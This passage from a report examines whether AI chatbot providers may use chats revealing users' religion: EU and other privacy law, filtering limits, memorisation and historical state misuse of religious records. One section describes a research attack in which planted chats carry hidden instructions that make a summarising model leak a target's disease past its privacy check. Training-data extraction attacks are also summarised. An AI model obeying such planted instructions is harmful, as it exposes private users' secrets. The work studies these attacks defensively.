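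### The adopted AI omnibus and the pending GDPR changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) explains that one part changes the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, and the other changes the GDPR and related laws. The GDPR part has moved more slowly.

The first part of the EU's reforms, which amends the AI Act, is now law. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the changes took effect in July. Most of them postpone deadlines, but one concerns sensitive data. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process special-category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.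 According to the law firm White & Case (2026), the Commission proposed to replace that provision with a new Article 4a, which would extend the permission beyond high-risk systems. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, concluded in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards on such data. Even so, permission to check whether a chatbot treats converts unfairly does not allow developers to train on everything converts write.

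The European Commission has proposed two additions to the GDPR for AI, both of which are still proposals. A new Article 88c would confirm legitimate interests as a basis for developing and running AI, and a new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that end up in that process. Under the exception's conditions, as reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), companies would have to take steps to avoid collecting such data and remove any they identified. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

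The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, narrows the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, where the company did not set out to handle sensitive data. It also drops Article 88c, on the ground that regulators had already accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI and a special article would add nothing.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) draft of 21 May went further. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages that guide a law's interpretation, excludes special-category data "collected through prompts during the deployment" of an AI system from the exception. For the convert, this is the most important sentence in the package because it would leave her chats under the existing ban while keeping the exception for things like scraped web pages.

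The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that it restores the article on legitimate interests as Article 88 bis, with a right to object. The Article 9 exception still covers only incidental remnants, and the company must delete any it finds. The governments did not change the definition of personal data, but they added an article under which coded data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone, much as in *EDPS v. SRB*.

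Even without the recital on prompts, a provider would struggle to call religion in its chats incidental. OpenAI has counted its users' religious requests, so it can hardly claim that it did not foresee them. The exception would not cover the count either, because the May draft excludes processing that requires the sensitive data, as counting requests by religion does. A company that trains on a published collection of chats made by someone else, such as ShareGPT52K, would have a better argument, since it did not collect the prompts while running its own system.

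The practical case for the exception is that AI developers gather so much text that some of it will reveal somebody's faith, whatever they do. If one sensitive item can bring a whole inseparable block of data under the ban, the present law seems to forbid much of modern AI training, yet no regulator acts as if it does. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommended adopting both the exception and Article 88c. The May draft gives the same reason for the exception, that the ban should not disproportionately hinder AI.

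AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, opposes an exception for AI because it considers the GDPR's current provisions sufficient. Latvia's government, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU, objected that an exception for one technology undermines a law meant to apply to all technologies. The privacy group noyb criticised the October text as a whole. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls the result "a digital expropriation of Europeans", and the group describes AI processing as automatically lawful under it.

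That overstates it because, as Cornelißen points out, the legitimate-interests test would still require companies to weigh their interests against people's. Article 88 bis also concerns only Article 6. A more serious weakness is that the duty to delete sensitive data begins when a company identifies it, so a company that looks less carefully has less to delete. The May draft tried to address this by requiring regular checks on whether the safeguards work.

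The package would also define scientific research, which could affect evaluation. AK Europa objects that the Commission's version would cover even predominantly commercial work. The May draft would require independence, a systematic method and verifiable, transparent results. A published study of religious questions might meet that definition, but an unpublished replay test almost certainly would not.

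None of this can become law until Parliament and the governments agree. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in early October that Parliament's camps were far apart. Its civil liberties and industry committees had, however, produced a joint draft in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), that draft largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027 and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October text. According to noyb, Germany supported it. The German objections reported in the press concerned cookies and trade secrets, so neither account suggests that Germany was defending religious data.

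### The United States, India and China

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and state laws differ. The table compares EU law with the laws of two states and with two national laws in Asia.

| Law | Status of religious belief | Training on the convert's chat | Access by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Ban with exceptions | Explicit consent, in practice | Under EU or national law; separate rules bind the police |
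| California: Consumer Privacy Act | Sensitive | Allowed, with a limited right to restrict it | Companies may answer subpoenas and help police |
| Maryland: Online Data Privacy Act | Sensitive | Probably forbidden, even with consent | Companies may answer subpoenas and help police |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act | No special category | Consent | Government can demand data and exempt its agencies |
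| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Sensitive | Separate consent and a showing of necessity | Companies must cooperate with security bodies |

California law lists religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive, but it mostly gives people a right to restrict use that they must exercise themselves. The exemption that OpenAI's promise follows narrows that right further. A provider could therefore train on the convert's question in California on terms that would look unlawful in France.

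Maryland's law, which has applied to companies' processing since April 2026, is stricter than California's and in one respect stricter than the GDPR. A company may collect, process or share sensitive data only where strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the person requested, and it may not sell such data at all. Most other states with general privacy laws let companies process sensitive data with the person's consent, but in Maryland consent does not make training on a chat necessary. Providers might argue that training "maintains" the chatbot, but this argument is weak for one person's question about fasting, since the chatbot works just as well without training on it. Maryland's list of sensitive data includes religious beliefs but not philosophical ones, so it does not protect the soldier.

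Both state laws bind companies but do little to restrain the government. Companies remain free to comply with subpoenas and cooperate with law enforcement, so a user who wants protection from the police has to look to constitutional law and the statutes on electronic communications.

India's 2023 data protection act treats all digital personal data alike, although a 2019 bill had listed religious belief as sensitive. A company can use what a convert volunteers in a chat for the purpose she gave it, which covers answering her. The act has no general basis of legitimate interests, so the company would normally need her consent to use the chat for training. Nobody has to decide whether her question about fasting is religious. But the act does not require a company to take more care with a secret that could endanger her than with a shopping list. The implementing rules of November 2025 gave companies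 eighteen months to prepare for the main duties.

The act gives much weaker protection against the state. The central government can exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order, and it can require companies to hand over information. The consent rules therefore offer little protection to a member of a religious minority who fears officials more than advertisers.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lists religious belief among the information whose leak could easily harm a person's dignity or safety. To process it, a company needs a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict safeguards. It must also obtain separate consent, meaning agreement to this use rather than to a bundle of terms, and explain how the processing could affect the person. As written, the law gives a convert about as much protection from a provider as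 European law does.

EU and Chinese law differ when the state seeks the data. In the EU, a separate directive allows the police to process data revealing belief only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, though national security lies outside EU law. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not enough by itself to justify sending data abroad. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires state bodies to stay within their legal powers, but they need no consent to carry out their statutory duties, and they need not inform the person where the law requires secrecy or notice would impede their work. China's Data Security Law, also from 2021, obliges companies to cooperate when police and state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations.

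## Can religious disclosures be removed before chats are used for training or evaluation?

European law seems to let a provider train on the convert's chats without asking her only if it first removes whatever reveals her belief. Software is good at finding email addresses and fairly good at finding names, but it can easily miss a message like hers. Even if it caught every such message, a reader might still guess a good deal from the rest of her chats.

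### Names and identifiers

The simplest tools mask text that fits a recognisable pattern, such as an email address or phone number. Names have no fixed pattern, so developers add named-entity recognition, software that marks people, places and organisations in text. spaCy, a widely used free package, also has a category for nationalities and religious or political groups, and would probably mark "Catholic". Some providers use a language model for the whole job. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), OpenAI runs one called Privacy Filter over chats before analysing them.

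These tools would leave the three invented messages unchanged. In the convert's later question about Daniel in flat 4, a tool would probably mask "Daniel" but might well leave the flat number and the mention of the fast.

Pattern matching also misses much of what it should catch. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT models. Its creators had already cleaned it with a rule-based tool, but a commercial detector run on a sample still flagged identifiers in more than 70% of queries. Some of these were false alarms, such as code mistaken for web addresses or names that may have belonged to fictional characters, but one was a real passport number.

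### Finding messages about religion

Developers use classifiers that sort messages by topic to find sensitive disclosures that contain no names. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for 5,000 English conversations from WildChat. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that is not an identifier, such as drug use or sexual preferences. Politics and religion together made up only 0.7%, though WildChat may have attracted people with something to hide from OpenAI, which would raise the share of other topics. The researchers read 20 conversations that GPT-4 had assigned to each topic and found that 87% of the labels were correct on average. This check doesn't measure how many religious conversations GPT-4 missed, and a filter based on its labels would leave those in the data.

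*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is a much larger study and found more religious disclosure. It collected 1,242,109 messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who were paid to donate their full histories. An open model, Llama 3.3, checked the messages for twenty kinds of personal information and found at least one kind in 34.5% of them. Of the messages with personal information, 2.98% concerned religion. That share ranged from 1.8% in Brazil to 4.1% in India. In total, about 12,800 messages concerned religion, or one in a hundred of all those collected. On average, users did not become more guarded as their histories grew.

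The count can include messages that reveal nothing about the user's religion, because the researchers told the model to treat whatever a user asks about as being about that user. A student's homework question on the Reformation could therefore count as a religious disclosure. The count can also miss disclosures, because the model gave each message only one label. The convert's question about her mother, for example, might have been labeled as family life.

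Because religious messages are rare, even a good classifier raises many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them religious, it would flag 900 correctly and 990 by mistake, so more than half of the messages it flagged would not be religious.

The provider then has to decide whether to remove a few words, the whole message, the conversation or all of the user's chats. Removing a few words would do little to protect the convert. Removing all her chats would protect her best, but it would also discard unrelated ones about recipes and taxes.

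### Fifty messages and one filter

A filter that catches 90% of religious messages will probably miss some from anyone who writes many of them. Suppose the convert has written 50 such messages. If each miss is independent of the others, the filter has about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of catching them all, and on average it misses five. A filter that caught 99% would have about a 60% chance of catching all 50, and raising that chance to 95% would require catching about 99.9% of messages.

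Misses are probably not independent, because people write in consistent ways. In the extreme case, a filter might catch every message from nine users in ten and none from the tenth. It would still catch 90% of messages, and 90% of users would have no messages left in the data, compared with 0.5% if misses were independent. But the tenth user would have all 50 messages left. A provider that published only the average catch rate would not show which case applied.

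The users a filter misses are likely to be people its developers did not have in mind. Zaman and Garimella ran their name-detection step only on English messages because the software would have been unreliable on Portuguese, Hindi or Urdu, and Mireshghallah and colleagues left out other languages altogether. If a convert avoids naming her faith out of habit and fear, a filter that misses one of her messages will probably miss the next.

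### What the remaining messages reveal

Zaman and Garimella tested how much a model can infer about users when a filter finds no explicit statements. They screened the donated chats for statements such as "I am Christian" and kept only the 1,057 users with no matches. Llama 3.3 read each history from the beginning, in steps of 5%, and guessed the user's age bracket, gender and country. For 212 Indian users who had answered a longer survey, it also guessed religion, choosing between Hindu, Muslim, Christian and other.

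The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall. For Hindus, precision is the share of users the model labelled Hindu who were Hindu, and recall is the share of Hindu users the model labelled correctly. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. A weighted F1 averages the groups' scores in proportion to their size, and a perfect score is 1.

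| Attribute | Users | Weighted F1 from chats | Score for always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 1,057 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Gender | 1,057 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Country | 1,057 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Religion | 212 | 0.79 | Not published; 0.71 if 80% are Hindu |

The last column matters because a program can score well without using the chats if one group is large enough. Zaman and Garimella give neither this baseline for religion nor the religious mix of the 212 users, but the baseline is easy to calculate for any mix. India's 2011 census counted about 80% of the population as Hindu. If the same were true of the 212 users, a program that always predicted "Hindu" would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be 0.89 for Hindus and zero for everyone else, or 0.71 when weighted by group size. The same calculation gives the published baselines for age, gender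 and country, to within rounding. If 86% of the users were Hindu, always predicting "Hindu" would match the model's 0.79. So the model may have learned a little about religion from the chats, or nothing.

The test also favored the model. After each step, the researchers compared its guess with the survey answer, and they stopped at the first correct one. The model therefore had up to twenty tries, while the constant answer had one. A stranger reading the convert's chats would not know when to stop guessing. The findings on age and country still hold, because the model's first guess was right for more than half of the users, and the largest group made up only about two-fifths of users in each case.

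A weighted score can also hide poor performance on small groups. Among the 212 Indian users, the model scored 0.90 on gender but recognised only 55% of the women. Zaman and Garimella publish no breakdown by religion, so the model might have recognised nearly all the Hindus and hardly any of the Christians.

Its explanations relied on stereotypes. It tended to treat programming and finance as signs that a user was male, and in the larger group it misclassified 95 of 359 women as men but only 9 of 698 men as women. If a provider inferred religion this way, it would miss people who don't fit the stereotype of their faith and assign others a faith they don't hold.

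For the same 212 users, the model identified religion better from searches than from chats, scoring 0.92 on YouTube searches and 0.84 on Google searches. The screening covered the chats but apparently not the searches, so some searches may have stated the user's religion outright. Still, cleaning the chats protects people less if the same company also holds their search history.

Zaman and Garimella conclude that removing personal messages one at a time is not enough. They suggest that developers consider a person's history as a whole, or paraphrase it to disguise their style. They concede that these methods lose more information and that few developers use them.

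### Who keeps the labels?

A filter has to mark religious messages before it can remove them, and each mark is linked to a user's account. If a convert only implied her new faith in her chats, a leaked list of marks could expose her more than the chats would, since it would make her faith explicit. European law may well treat the list itself as data about her religious belief.

The safest place to label a message as religious is the user's own device. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes a study in which a script on each donor's computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. A chat app could scan for religious content in the same way and ask the provider to keep a message out of training. The provider would still receive the message, because it has to answer it, and a flag that meant "religious" would reveal the message's subject. A flag that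 covered religion, health, sex and money alike would reveal much less, especially if people could also set it by hand on any chat.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also suggest using on-device detection to warn people before they send something sensitive. A warning would help someone who pastes in a colleague's phone number by accident, but it would do less for the convert, who already knows that her question is sensitive and needs an answer to it.

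Software on a provider's servers can label a message, drop it and discard the label within seconds. But engineers have a reason to keep some labels longer, because they can't measure what the filter misses without examples. Somebody also has to read those examples. In Zaman and Garimella's study, one author checked the categories of 200 flagged messages by hand. A provider could test its filter on invented messages instead, but these would contain only the kinds of disclosure its engineers had thought of.

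Access also depends on whether the provider keeps the link between label and account. Anthropic analyses chats with a tool called Clio, which normally produces only anonymous totals. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic explains that it also runs a version to find abuse. Results from that version can be traced to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff can view them. The same technique could as easily produce a list of people who ask about fasting. OpenAI's published totals by religion don't show how long the company kept the labels behind them.

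### What a trained model can repeat

Removing religious disclosures matters more before training than before evaluation, because a provider can't easily undo training. During training, a model learns to predict each next word of a text, and it mostly picks up general patterns. But its parameters can also store a passage that is unusual or appears many times, and the model may then continue that passage word for word when someone types the opening.

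Researchers have repeatedly shown that language models can memorise their training data. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and online chat conversations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including passages that occurred in only one training document. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, a large open model, had memorised some famous books almost entirely.

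Those books are widely copied and quoted on the web, which probably explains much of that result. A model is far less likely to repeat a question that the convert typed once. It is more likely to repeat a prayer request naming a sick man if thirty parishioners each paste it into a chatbot to translate. All three tests looked for public text, so they don't measure how often models repeat their users' chats.

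Masking names before training would make it less harmful for a model to repeat the rest of a message. But Zaman and Garimella point out that memorisation and inference need different remedies. Keeping the convert's chats out of training prevents a model from reciting them, though a model that has never seen them could still guess her religion if somebody gave it her log.

### Reporting only groups

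A provider can learn how people use its chatbot without showing anyone the chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic's tool does this. A model writes a short description of each chat, with instructions to leave out private details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few chats or accounts. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check deletes any summary that contains private information. Analysts see only what is left. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

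Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people, so information that could identify a small congregation should qualify too. Their system, Clio, put 94% of 19,476 invented chats with known topics in the right category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no cluster in the final output contained private data. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because it is hard to give one for free-text summaries.

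Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to outside researchers on a trial basis. *Enabling independent research* describes studies by three institutions in 2026. The Stanford and Oxford studies each drew on about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May.

### An attack on group summaries

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, not Anthropic's live system. In their attack, an outsider who already knows a few facts about someone plants chats that resemble that person's. Clio groups the planted chats with the real one, and hidden instructions in them lead the summarising model to include the person's secret in its summary. The test used 100 invented medical chats among 1,000 real ones from WildChat, and the attacker tried to learn each person's disease.

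When Claude models ran the pipeline, an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom named the right disease in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a guess from those facts alone. A more cautious version of the attack, which answered only when a summary contained a disease, gave no answer for about 83% of targets and was right about all the others. The automatic privacy check passed all 163 summaries, across four families of models, from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease.

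The attack weakens as the collection grows. It exposed 2% of the targets when the collection held 100,000 chats and the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic's studies are larger than that, and the company told the researchers that it was working on better filtering and tighter access. It also commissioned an outside audit for the 2026 trial, and the auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, who plants chats before a study begins. One of the three works at Google, whose researchers are building a rival method, but the objection seems fair. The three tested the attack on medical records and software keys, not on religion. But someone who suspects the convert would know her age and town, and would have only a handful of religions to choose between.

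### Differential privacy

The rival method gives a guarantee in place of a stack of precautions. Differential privacy limits how much any one chat can change what the analysts see. Take two collections, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes the convert's chat. A program M satisfies the definition if, for every possible set of results E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Smaller values of either protect her more. If ε is 1, including her chat can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the δ allowance, so someone who sees the results learns little about whether her chat was included.

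*Urania* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system of this kind for summarising conversations, and *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer one from Google. A model reduces each chat to a short summary and a few keywords. The software limits how many keywords each chat may contribute, counts them, adds random noise to the counts and drops any keyword whose noisy count doesn't pass a threshold. A model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords. A word like "fasting" that appears in thousands of chats would be kept, but the name of the convert's village almost certainly wouldn't.

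Cohen and colleagues found that *Urania* deteriorates quickly under strict privacy settings, when it can no longer form a sensible number of groups. Their own system produces fewer, broader topics. At the strictest setting, it makes no use of the chats and lists whatever topics the model would predict.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of *Urania* with very weak privacy settings. With ε at 25 and Claude models running the system, the share of the attacker's answers that were correct fell from 100% to 48%. The formal guarantee at that setting is almost worthless, since e^25 is about 72 billion, so the noise gave much more protection in practice than the guarantee did. With ε at 50, the share rose to 65%.

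The guarantee also usually covers only one chat, and believers write many. If the convert has 50 chats about her faith and ε is 1 for each, the combined limit is e^50, which is too large to protect her. Cohen and colleagues let a provider apply the guarantee to all of a person's chats together, but this loses more detail.

The lost detail tends to be about small groups. A threshold that hides the convert's village also hides a festival that only a few hundred users ask about. Tejeda y Moreno noticed that modern Pagans were absent from OpenAI's published figures. A report with strict privacy protections might still leave them out even if OpenAI tried to count them.

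### What removal costs

Filtering can also disadvantage believers. If a provider drops every religious message from training, its model still learns what Lent is from books and websites, but it loses examples of how people ask about their faith in ordinary life, such as how to keep a fast when nobody else at home is fasting. Evidence on how much this harms a model is limited, and the case for concern is mostly indirect.

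Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in the same four countries. OpenAI's standard list of 24 topics doesn't separate questions about religious practice from questions about symptoms. When the researchers used software to find topics in each country's chats, religious questions emerged as a distinct use in Nigeria and Pakistan. A filter that removed about one message in a hundred would hardly affect the average user, but in those two countries it would remove one of the distinct things people use chatbots for. Models already make mistakes with religious users. For example, Naous and colleagues, cited by Zaman and Garimella, found that models writing in Arabic produced scenes of people having a beer after prayers.

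More training on private chats might not correct such mistakes, and leaving religious chats out of evaluation could do more harm than leaving them out of training. If no test includes a question like the convert's, nobody learns that a safety classifier mislabels her fast as an eating disorder. Summaries of groups of chats can recover some of this information. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find subjects on which Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged too many chats or too few, and the same method could reveal a cluster of harmless questions about fasting that had been flagged.

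A provider could also pay people of different faiths to donate old chats or write new ones, much as Garimella's teams paid their donors. The religious questions would then come from people who had agreed to the use. But a woman hiding her conversion from her family is unlikely to sign up, so someone would still have to invent questions like hers.

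## How have states used religious data against people?

A provider that marks its users' religious chats creates a list of believers, even if it does so to protect them. Governments have obtained such lists, or the secrets that would go into them, from priests, jailers, town halls, phones and universities. Some governments used them to arrest and kill people. In the most recent case, an American agency wanted a list of Jewish employees to investigate antisemitism, and many of the people it meant to help objected.

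### Confession in imperial Russia

In 1722 Peter the Great ordered Orthodox priests to report anyone who confessed a plan against the ruler or the state and would not give it up. The order came in a supplement to the Spiritual Regulation, the law that had put the Church under a council answerable to the tsar. Peter's officials reasoned that such a person had not repented, so the confession was not genuine and reporting it did not break the seal of confession. Peter also had a personal reason to distrust confessors. In 1718 investigators learned that his son Alexei had once confessed to wishing his father dead, and that the priest had told him God would forgive it.

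The priest took his report to the political police, who could question the suspect under torture. Historians agree on the text of the order but can't easily tell how often priests obeyed it, because a priest who kept quiet left no record. The conflict continued after Peter's death. *Political Accusations Against the Orthodox Clergy During the Reign of Anna Ioannovna* (Golovanov, 2025) examines the Secret Chancellery's dealings with clergy in the 1730s, including breaches of confessional secrecy.

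Russian authorities also used lists of who had come to confession. A church council of 1666–67 told priests to keep these lists. The council wanted to bring people to the sacraments, but it also condemned the Old Believers, who rejected recent changes to the Church's rites. Kizenko (2021), in *Good for the Souls*, a history of confession in the Russian Empire, explains that missing confession became the most convenient sign that someone might be an Old Believer. In 1716 Peter the Great fined people who skipped their yearly confession and made registered Old Believers pay double tax. The lists did not record what people said in confession, but officials inferred people's beliefs from their absence.

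Kizenko finds that the state's role in confession did not automatically make Russians distrust the sacrament. Yearly confession rates were highest in the last decades of the nineteenth century. But the authorities expected everyone to confess once a year, so attendance is weak evidence of how much people admitted. It therefore gives only weak support to the bloggers who doubt that people need legal secrecy before they will confide.

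### A taped confession in Oregon

In April 1996 the Lane County Jail in Oregon recorded a prisoner, Conan Wayne Hale, confessing to a Catholic priest. The jail taped about 90% of Hale's conversations with anyone except his lawyers, as routine monitoring unrelated to religion. The tape then became evidence in a murder inquiry, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Mockaitis v. Harcleroad* (9th Cir. 1997).

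Hale was a suspect in the killing of three teenagers. A jail supervisor told a detective that Hale had arranged to confess to a priest, Father Timothy Mockaitis. The two men spoke by telephone through a glass partition, and jail staff gave the detective a tape of the conversation. The detective asked a judge for a warrant to use it, arguing that it probably contained an admission of murder because Catholics must fully acknowledge their wrongdoing before a priest absolves them. The judge agreed. The tape was transcribed, and two deputy prosecutors listened to it.

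The Los Angeles Times' *Tape of Jailhouse Confession Passes Legal, Not Moral, Challenge* describes enormous public pressure on the district attorney, Doug Harcleroad, to solve the case. Harcleroad later conceded that taping a confession, though legal, was "simply not right". Mockaitis and his archbishop sued. The appeals court held that the taping and seizure had violated the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which limits how far government may burden religious practice, and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It ordered an injunction protecting confidential conversations with clergy of any faith, because the jail's promise to stop taping covered only conversations with Catholic clergy.

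The Fourth Amendment ground matters more now because the Supreme Court ruled in June 1997 that Congress could not impose the Religious Freedom Restoration Act on the states. By that November, Prison Legal News' *Fourth Amendment Forbids Taping of Jail Confession to Clergy* (1997) described the law as defunct.

The ruling rests on facts that both sides accepted, which makes this the best documented of the historical cases. But the court did not order the tape destroyed, because Hale wanted it for his defence. He knew that the jail recorded his visits, and he had admitted only to burglaries he had already confessed to the police, while blaming another man for the murders. Mockaitis also lost his claim under the federal wiretapping law, because the jailers taped nearly everything in the ordinary course of their work. A provider that logs every conversation could similarly argue that it has no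 special interest in the religious ones.

### The Dutch registers

By 1940 Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident for ordinary administration, recording the person's address, family and religion. In January 1941, eight months after Germany invaded, the occupation government ordered anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register separately, under threat of prison. It defined Jews by descent but relied on religious records to establish descent, since a grandparent who had belonged to a Jewish congregation counted as Jewish.

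Dutch officials collected and checked the registration forms, and the German security police received the resulting lists. About 160,000 people registered, of whom the occupiers classed some 140,000 as fully Jewish. Amsterdam's officials drew a map with a dot for every ten Jewish residents. From July 1942 the Germans deported about 107,000 people, and only around 5,000 of them survived.

Historians disagree about how much the Dutch population registers contributed to the death rate among Jews in the Holocaust. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) treats the Dutch system as a leading example of population data making persecution more efficient. A comprehensive register made it hard to disappear, because the police could check a forged identity card against the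 original entry. Members of the resistance also saw the registers as a danger, and in March 1943 they set fire to the Amsterdam registry. The fire destroyed only about 15% of the cards, and the Germans executed most of the attackers they caught.

But the occupiers registered Jews in Belgium too, and the French police kept a card index of Jews in Paris, so registration alone can't explain the gap. Griffioen and Zeller, who compared the three countries, stress how firmly the German police controlled deportations in the Netherlands and how late large-scale hiding networks developed there. Croes found that survival varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although all used the same registration system. He puts more weight on how hard the local police hunted for people in hiding.

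Croes's finding is a good argument against treating the registers as the main cause. They may still have contributed, because a uniform system could have raised the danger everywhere while other factors caused the differences between towns. The registers probably mattered most early on, when the police needed names and addresses, and less once the remaining Jews had gone into hiding.

### Xinjiang

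The Chinese authorities in Xinjiang, a north-western region where Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples live, have built the largest known system for finding people by their religious behaviour. They describe it as counter-terrorism, and attacks did take place, including a 2014 market bombing that killed dozens of people. From 2017 they detained very large numbers of Muslims, often without trial, in what they called vocational training centres. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that these detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

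Much of the evidence about how the police chose people comes from an app that officers used. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy and, for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), had a Berlin security firm analyse its code. Officers enter details as minor as a person's blood type or the colour of their car, and the app sends them to a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines them with records from checkpoints, cameras and other sources. When the platform detects something unusual, such as high electricity use or a phone registered to somebody else, the app sends an officer instructions to investigate.

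The app lists 36 types of people as deserving attention. Some are openly religious, such as those who preach without permission or collect money for a mosque too enthusiastically. Others seldom talk to their neighbours or often avoid using the front door. The code shows what the designers wanted officers to look for, but not how faithfully officers followed the prompts or how many people they detained as a result.

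A leaked internal bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two in three, to the centres and placed 706 under criminal detention.

In February 2020, researchers and news organisations published the Karakax list, a 137-page document from Karakax County that shows officials' reasons for detaining individuals. It covers 311 people with relatives abroad, along with their families, neighbours and friends, more than 3,000 people in all. Officials noted how often family members prayed, whether anyone had gone on a pilgrimage and how religious the atmosphere at home was, then recommended release or further detention. They had detained one woman for once wearing a veil and a man for opening a link that led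 to a foreign website. The most common reason for detention was having too many children.

The list has no official stamp, and Chinese officials rejected it as a fabrication. Adrian Zenz, who led the best-known analysis, checked names and identity numbers against other leaked government files and found that they matched. Relatives abroad also recognised people on it. This is strong evidence that the list is genuine, but it covers only people in one county who had a connection abroad, so it can't show how common each reason was across Xinjiang.

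The police also searched phones for particular files. They required people to install an app that computed a fingerprint for each file on the phone, a short string of characters derived from its contents, and compared it with the fingerprints of about 50,000 files that the police treated as violent or terrorist. Human Rights Watch analysed the list of these files, which came from a leaked police database, in 2023. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018 the police ran nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones in Ürümqi, the regional capital, and found matches on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860.

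The list's stated purpose was to find terrorism. Human Rights Watch used file names and metadata to identify about 1,000 different files among those matches on people's phones. Some 57% were ordinary religious material, including readings from every chapter of the Quran, while 9% showed violence and 4% called for it. Human Rights Watch could not determine the nature of many others.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned several ChatGPT accounts that seemed to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs and others classed as high-risk. Another wanted promotional material for a tool that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used its models to carry out the surveillance, and it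 could not confirm that either system existed. It learned of the requests by monitoring chats, the practice that worries the convert.

### Muslims in New York

After the September 2001 attacks, the New York Police Department set up a small team, later known as the Demographics Unit, to map where Muslims lived, ate, shopped and prayed. Its officers visited cafés and bookshops and wrote down what they overheard. Informers reported on sermons in mosques, and an undercover officer went on a rafting trip with Muslim students and noted how often they prayed. The department said it needed to know where a terrorist might hide or recruit.

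Associated Press reporters used internal police documents to reveal the New York Police Department's surveillance of Muslims in 2011 and 2012, so what officers collected is well documented. Thomas Galati, who commanded the department's intelligence division, testified in a June 2012 deposition that the surveillance unit's reports had not produced a lead or triggered a terrorism investigation since he took charge in 2006. He still thought the information was useful because, for instance, knowing which cafés attracted speakers of a certain language would help detectives find a suspect quickly.

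That defence has some merit, but six years without a lead is a poor result from watching thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. The department disbanded the unit in 2014. It later settled lawsuits by agreeing, among other limits, not to open investigations in which religion was a substantial factor and to let a civilian lawyer sit in on some decisions. Mosque leaders and students told researchers that they had become afraid to discuss politics or trust newcomers, effects that the police reports did not record.

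### A prayer app

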